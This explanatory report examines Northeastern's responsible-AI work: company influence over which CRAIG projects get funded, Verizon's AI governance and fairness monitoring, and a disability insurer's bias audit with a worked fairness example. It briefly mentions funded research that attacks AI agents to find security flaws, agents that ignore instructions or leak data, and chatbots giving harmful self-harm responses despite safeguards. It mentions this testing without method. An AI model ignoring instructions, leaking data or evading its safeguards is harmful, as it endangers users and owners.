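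*Resources* also briefly describes more than 30 other projects. None of these descriptions mentions a question that a subcommittee of the institute's own board resolved. Confidentiality or a lack of requests could explain this.

### CRAIG and its members

CRAIG is a research center separate from the practice. It belongs to a National Science Foundation (NSF) program in which universities do research that a group of companies pays for and can use. Ohio State University leads the center, with Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers as partners. The Translational Data Analytics Institute's *TDAI Affiliate Faculty to Lead New NSF-Funded Center on Responsible AI* (2025) announced the NSF's award on 27 August, and the four universities had formed the center by 21 October, according to Axios' *Ohio State preps for an AI-driven future* (2025). The award is worth $1.47 million, according to Ohio State Alumni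 Magazine.

Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State, directs CRAIG. John Basl, one of the three philosophers on the advisory board in 2022, runs the Northeastern site. Canca supports the center publicly but isn't one of its directors.

In November 2026 CRAIG listed eleven company members: American Family Insurance, Cardinal Health, Cisco, Ford, Fortive, Honda, Merck, Meta, Nationwide, NetJets and Worthington Steel. Large companies pay $50,000 a year and get two votes on the Industry Advisory Board, while smaller ones pay $25,000 and get one. The NSF's money covers administration, so the research depends mainly on these dues.

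Members also get early access to results, a royalty-free licence to use any inventions, and introductions to students they might hire. CRAIG also lists an enhanced reputation as a benefit, which a company can gain even if it never uses the research.

### How companies choose the research

Each year academics and companies meet to identify gaps in what they know. The academics then propose projects to fill the gaps and carry out the ones the companies choose to fund. CRAIG invited its first proposals on 1 April 2026. In May, its leaders and the companies were to pick eight to ten finalists, who would each give a 20-minute pitch in early June. The companies would make the final choice by 15 June. Most awards were to be between $50,000 and $75,000 for one year, and each project would have an industry adviser.

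Canca thinks this arrangement protects the research. She said in Northeastern University's *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center* that it lets academics work to their usual standards "without raising any doubt that industry influences our research or our objectivity". The article explains that companies identify problems and researchers propose projects to address them, but it doesn't mention that the companies then decide which projects get funded.

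Her claim is plausible for the results of a study. Once the companies fund a project, the academics are supposed to carry it out to scholarly standards, and no single company controls the budget. If all eleven members paid the full rate, each would have 2 of the 22 votes. The NSF also provides rules for running and evaluating such centers.

The claim is much less plausible for the choice of questions. Every member could use, for example, a tool for recording what an AI system did. But a study of whether insurers should let AI reject claims at all could only cause trouble for the two insurers, and the other companies would have little reason to pay for it, so it might never start even if it would be perfectly objective. CRAIG's selection criteria include "responsiveness to industry needs", and Baylor University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance* tells prospective members that they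 can help prioritize projects "aligned with your business needs".

CRAIG is funding four projects for 2026–27, all led from Ohio State. Three are computer science projects about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One audits the data that agents access, another attacks agents automatically to find security flaws, and the third enforces the order of priority among an agent's instructions and records the agent's decisions. The fourth, from the business school, is about whether methods for making operations more efficient can help companies scale up responsible AI.

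These are useful subjects, and agents that ignore instructions or leak data can harm the public as well as their owners. But the call for proposals also invited work on who should pay for injuries that AI causes, how AI affects workers' health, and how organizations should resolve ethical dilemmas. None of the four project titles mentions these topics. Basl wants to study what happens when a whole industry relies on one model, so that a person it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply, but none of the four projects is about that either. This is only one round, and the rejected proposals aren't public, so the academics may simply have submitted more work on agents.

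Companies may also have some influence at the end of a project. NSF (2020) gave 90 days as the typical delay before researchers at such centers can publish, and older NSF program rules included a review of publications among the standard terms. A three-month delay does little harm, but a review could do more if members can object to conclusions as well as ask for the removal of trade secrets. CRAIG should publish its own terms for delays and reviews. Outsiders also can't easily watch the selection, since according to the NSF's *IUCRC IAB Calendar*, visitors to the industry boards' meetings have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

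Canca's better argument for CRAIG is practical. She says responsible AI is typically the first thing companies cut from a project, and the companies that do approach researchers usually want basic help because they are just starting. A shared fund that companies have already paid into is harder to cut, and it can pay for newer work and for testing that work in real businesses. She hopes the center will grow until its members can set standards and agree on which tool suits which problem. If it does, the limits on its research agenda will matter more, because companies outside the center may adopt those standards too.

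CRAIG also plans to support 30 doctoral researchers over five years, as well as Northeastern students on work placements and hundreds of others through summer programs and courses. An award of $50,000 to $75,000 will probably pay for about one doctoral student for a year. Four awards a year would support at most about 20 students over five years, with one year of funding each, so the center will need more members or other money to reach 30.

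## Governance and auditing: Verizon and a disability insurer

Unlike CRAIG's members, the institute's consulting clients pay for work on their own systems, and much less of that work becomes public. Verizon hired the institute to help it govern AI across the business. A disability insurer, which the institute hasn't named, wanted to know whether a single predictive model was biased.

### What the institute built for Verizon

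Baeza-Yates, then director of research, told a summit on Northeastern's Oakland campus that Verizon had asked for help implementing AI responsibly. According to Northeastern Global News, the Institute for Experiential AI created a method for monitoring fairness as part of Verizon's risk-assessment framework. The institute also lists a responsible AI roadmap, the risk-assessment framework and technical metrics for evaluating models.

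Verizon and the institute were probably working together by 2023. That October, Xuning Tang, whom the institute's sales slides later list as Verizon's associate director of responsible AI, joined Canca and Baeza-Yates on a conference panel about putting responsible AI into practice, according to the agenda (Northeastern University, 2023). VentureBeat reported that Verizon published its responsible AI roadmap in 2024 in a white paper with Northeastern. In the slides, Tang says that the program lets Verizon explore AI "in a way that is safe" (Northeastern University). This is limited evidence that Verizon was satisfied, because Tang worked on the program and the institute chose the quotation to attract customers.

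The slides describe a risk framework for "all AI initiatives" at an international telecom company, probably Verizon. A risk-based framework concentrates effort on the systems that could do the most harm. For example, a tool that summarizes internal meetings might need only a short form. A model that decides which customers must pay a deposit would need fairness tests and a legal review, because its mistakes cost people money. The institute's web pages don't give Verizon's risk categories or the scores that trigger further review, and visitors have to submit their details to get the case study. Outsiders can examine the police toolkit's questionnaires much more easily.

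Fairness monitoring means measuring how a system treats different groups, and repeating the measurement after launch. VentureBeat reported that Verizon predicts which of its more than 100 million customers are likely to leave. In a hypothetical case, such a model decides who gets a discount, and at launch it identifies 70% of departing customers among both the old and the young. A year later, a rival introduces a cheap plan for pensioners. Older customers now leave for a reason absent from the model's training data, and the model identifies only 50% of those who leave. A test before launch would have missed this gap. Wael Mahmoud, a machine learning lead at Airbnb, warned the Oakland summit that populations shift, so a fairness constraint that works now may not work in a few years.

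Monitoring also requires usable data. Craig Silliman, a Verizon executive who oversaw much of its AI work, said the company's data sat in 29,000 sources with no common taxonomy, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon’s AI strategy keeps human in the loop*. If two departments record age differently, an analyst can't compare age groups across them without a lot of data cleaning. A phone company may also not know its customers' race or whether they have a disability, in which case it can't directly measure gaps between those groups.

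Baeza-Yates thought the method's impact would depend on the people using it and the support they get. "It's not just the workflows, it's the people," he said, and asked what roles and skills they need. In the discount example, an analyst has to notice that the drop to 50% is too large to be chance. Somebody who knows the market has to work out why it happened, and a manager has to be able to suspend the discounts or order a new model. A lawyer may need to judge whether the gap is illegal. One of Verizon's lawyers described a job of this kind at an event at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. The job involves reviewing any AI use case, including how the company trains the model and what information goes into it.

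### How Verizon reviews its AI

Verizon describes a program much broader than the institute's work. In 2024 Michael Raj, a vice president in charge of AI for its network, told VentureBeat's audience that data scientists had to register their models with a central team, which made sure the models got a security review. Verizon had also moved its governance work into a single "AI and Data" organization. A Responsible AI unit there was the single point of contact for questions about AI safety and worked with the security and procurement departments.

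By May 2025 Verizon had an "AI Registry", which its chief data officer, Kalyani Sekar, described in CDO Magazine's *How Verizon Built a Trusted Data Foundation for AI* (2025). Anyone who wants to build or change a model first explains the purpose in ordinary business language, then lists the data they will use, how they will transform it and which decisions the result will inform. The privacy, legal and business teams review the entry before the project can go ahead. A framework for "all AI initiatives" needs a record like this so that reviewers know which models to assess.

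Verizon has two councils above the reviewers. Mano Mannoochahr, its chief data, analytics and AI officer, chairs a monthly AI council of senior vice presidents, and an operating council handles tactical problems before they reach the AI council, according to CDO Magazine's *Verizon CDAIO Mano Mannoochahr on Governing AI at Unprecedented Scale* (2025). Employees must take a course covering bias and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) before using AI tools. In CDO Magazine's *I Can’t Wait to Send AI Agents to Compliance Training* (2025), Mannoochahr also said that models go through peer review, legal evaluation and ethical oversight before any of them goes into production.

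Not all of this can be credited to the practice. The institute claims credit for the roadmap, the risk framework, the metrics and the fairness monitoring, but neither it nor Verizon has linked the registry, the councils or the compulsory course to Northeastern. Verizon might well have introduced them anyway. Its competitor AT&T also has a council of senior leaders that reviews high-risk uses before deployment and oversees compulsory training, according to AT&T's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

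It is also unclear how well the program works. Verizon's *Responsible Business Update 2024* commits the company to five principles: governance, privacy, human rights and responsibility to society, technical robustness, and transparency, which includes "clearly explaining" how it governs, uses and monitors AI. But Verizon doesn't seem to have published how many models its reviewers have rejected or changed, or any gap that the fairness monitoring found. The update lists several outside checks on Verizon's cybersecurity, including a periodic maturity assessment and an annual review of its payment systems, but none on responsible AI. An outside check of the AI program would be an obvious next step, preferably by somebody other than the institute that helped design it.

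Mannoochahr said that Verizon judges AI by largely the same metrics as before, such as customer retention, network quality and growth. Those are reasonable measures of whether AI helps the business, but a model could improve all of them while serving a small group of customers badly.

Verizon would also like governments to leave more to such internal programs. In March 2025, it urged the White House's science office to avoid new AI laws where existing ones are sufficient, and to override state rules that it thought responded to "hypothetical and often overstated potential harms" (Verizon, 2025). The company has a fair point about the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules. But with fewer outside rules, customers would depend more on a review process whose results they can't see.

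### More automation in 2025 and 2026

When Raj spoke in 2024, the main plan for customer service was an assistant that would find information for human staff, who would still handle the roughly 20% of issues that need a person. By October 2025 Verizon had hundreds of AI agents in development, and some were already in production, assembling offers for shoppers. Mannoochahr wanted a human in the loop "on critical things". In November 2026 the chief executive, Dan Schulman, expected AI to automate much of customer service, according to Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer* (2026).

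The network is changing in the same direction. *Verizon outlines AI-driven roadmap for autonomous networks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes plans for systems that find the cause of a fault and correct it without direct human involvement. Verizon will still set the goals and guardrails, according to *Where the agentic world kicks in* (Blackman, 2026). *Verizon-Google Cloud AI deal spans service, network, data* (de Looper, 2026) reports that the company is also extending its long partnership with Google Cloud into a company-wide overhaul of customer service, network operations and data.

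These changes make the institute's fairness monitoring more important and probably harder to do. A shop assistant may notice that the software keeps suggesting expensive plans to elderly customers, but when an agent makes the offer itself, no employee is there to notice. The registry also works best for a model with one purpose that its builders can describe in advance. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so the reviewers would have to compare what it offered to different groups. Verizon's most detailed public accounts of its review process seem to date from 2025, so it isn't clear whether the fairness method now covers agents.

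### The insurer's audit

Long-term disability insurance replaces part of people's income while illness or injury keeps them from working. A claim often ends because the person has recovered enough to return to work, but it can also end with a settlement or a death. The insurer had an AI system that predicted how claims would resolve. According to the Institute for Experiential AI, its audit included stakeholder interviews, data analysis, and tests of group and individual fairness across demographic and socio-economic factors.

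An outside auditor often starts out knowing little about how a model was developed. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) compares the job to a home inspector's, because the auditor examines a finished model, sometimes without access to the people who made it. Interviews can fill some of the gaps. The most important thing to ask the insurer's staff is what they do with a prediction. If the model predicts that a claim will resolve soon, they might offer the claimant help with returning to work, or they might look for grounds to stop paying. The same error would do very different damage in the two cases. Claimants could also describe what the insurer's attention is like, though the institute hasn't said whether it interviewed any.

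The data analysis has to establish what the model learned from. Suppose the insurer used to press manual workers harder than office workers to give up their claims. Its records would contain many "resolved" claims from manual workers who were still ill, and a model trained on those records would predict that similar claims will also resolve. The auditor would need to check why past claims ended as well as how many did.

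It would also help to know who built the model, but the institute's description of the disability audit doesn't name the developer. The institute's AI Solutions Hub makes similar tools, including a system for a workers' compensation insurer that scores the complexity of claims and sends each one to a suitable handler. That project included a responsible AI assessment, so the institute assessed a system its own engineers had built.

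### Group and individual fairness

Group fairness means that a chosen statistic is equal or nearly equal across groups. The statistic might be how often the model flags people, how often it makes a particular error, or how often its flags are right. An auditor can calculate it from a table of predictions and outcomes.

Individual fairness means that the model treats similar people similarly. In mathematical terms, the difference between two people's scores should be no larger than some fixed multiple of the distance between them:

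|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

Here x and y are two claimants, and L determines how much their scores may differ for a given distance. An auditor can test this by looking for pairs of claimants who have the same injury, age and treatment but very different scores. The auditor can also change one detail in a claimant's file, such as the postcode, and see whether the score changes.

The distance is hard to define. A roofer with a bad back will probably need longer to return to work than an accountant with the same injury, so occupation seems relevant. But occupation also tracks income and education, the kind of socio-economic factors the audit examined. The gap between the roofer's and the accountant's scores is acceptable if the auditor counts them as different, but is evidence of bias if the auditor counts them as similar.

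A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. It could make the same number of errors in two groups but give very different scores to nearly identical claimants within each group. It could also treat every pair of similar claimants alike but flag one group much less often because its members have more serious injuries.

### A worked example

Even an auditor who tests only for group fairness has to choose a statistic. In this invented example, the model flags claims it predicts will resolve. Groups A and B have 100 claims each.

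| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that resolve | 60 | 40 |
| Claims that don't resolve | 40 | 60 |
| Correct flags (80% of resolving claims) | 48 | 32 |
| Wrong flags (10% of the others) | 4 | 6 |
| Total flags | 52 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 84% |

The model flags claims in group B 0.73 times as often as in group A (38 ÷ 52). Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But the model's error rates are the same in both groups, where it misses 20% of the claims that resolve and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Its flags are less reliable in group B, where about one in six is wrong, compared with one in 13 in group A.

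Better programming wouldn't make these disagreements go away. If r is the share of a group's claims that resolve, then:

Share of flags that are right = 0.8r ÷ (0.8r + 0.1(1 − r))

This gives 0.48 ÷ 0.52 for group A and 0.32 ÷ 0.38 for group B. If the model makes any wrong flags and r differs between the groups, equal error rates always make the flags more reliable in one group than in the other.

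Suppose the insurer insists on 52 flags in each group. Only 40 of group B's claims resolve, so at least 12 of its flags would be wrong. The model would then wrongly flag at least 20% of the group's continuing claims, twice the rate in group A, and at most 77% of its flags would be right. The insurer could instead make flags about equally reliable in both groups by cutting group B's wrong flags from six to three, but people in group A whose claims continue would then be twice as likely as those in group B to be wrongly flagged.

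The auditor therefore has to choose a measure and justify it by what a flag leads to. If it leads to an investigation, a wrong flag means that someone who is still ill has to defend their income. A sensible measure is then the share of continuing claims that the model wrongly flags, which is equal for the two groups. If a flag leads to coaching for a return to work, the auditor might look first at the share of people who could have gone back but got no help because the model missed them. That share is 20% in both groups. But if coaching also helps people whom the model expects to stay ill, group B has a reasonable complaint, because it gets 38 places to group A's 52 even though it has more people who need them.

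None of these measures can detect a problem in the outcomes themselves. If group A's claims resolve more often because the insurer wrongly cut off some of the group's members, those cut-offs appear in the table as correct predictions, so the auditor also has to investigate the data and interview staff.

With only 52 and 38 flags, the gap between 92% and 84% could easily be due to chance, so a real audit would need many more claims. It should also choose its measures before calculating the results. An auditor who tried all of them and reported only the equal error rates would give the client a misleadingly good impression of the model, even though the report contained nothing false.

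### What the institute has published

The insurer received recommendations on reducing bias, monitoring the model and developing a framework for responsible AI and data governance. The practice sells help with developing such frameworks, but the advice may still have been good.

The institute wrote both accounts of its work, and its public summary of the audit is three sentences long and gives no measured results. The summary omits the number of claims, the groups, the fairness measures and the size of any gap, so a reader can't tell whether the model was fair or whether the insurer changed it. Omitting the fairness measures is particularly unfortunate because, as the example shows, whether a model is judged fair can depend on the measure used.

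The evidence about Verizon is better because the client is named, its staff have spoken publicly about the program, and it confirms in its own reports that it reviews AI by risk. But this only establishes that the program exists. Neither Verizon nor the institute seems to have published figures comparing how Verizon's systems treated customers before and after the institute's work.

Confidentiality explains some of this, since an insurer has little reason to publicize any finding that its model treated some claimants unfairly. The team does publish testing work when it isn't working for a client. A 2025 study, which Northeastern lists in Canca's press coverage, found that chatbots could still give harmful responses about self-harm despite their safety features. As with the advisory board's cases, the institute could publish anonymous summaries of its audits if clients agreed, giving the fairness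 measures it used, why it chose them and the gaps it found.
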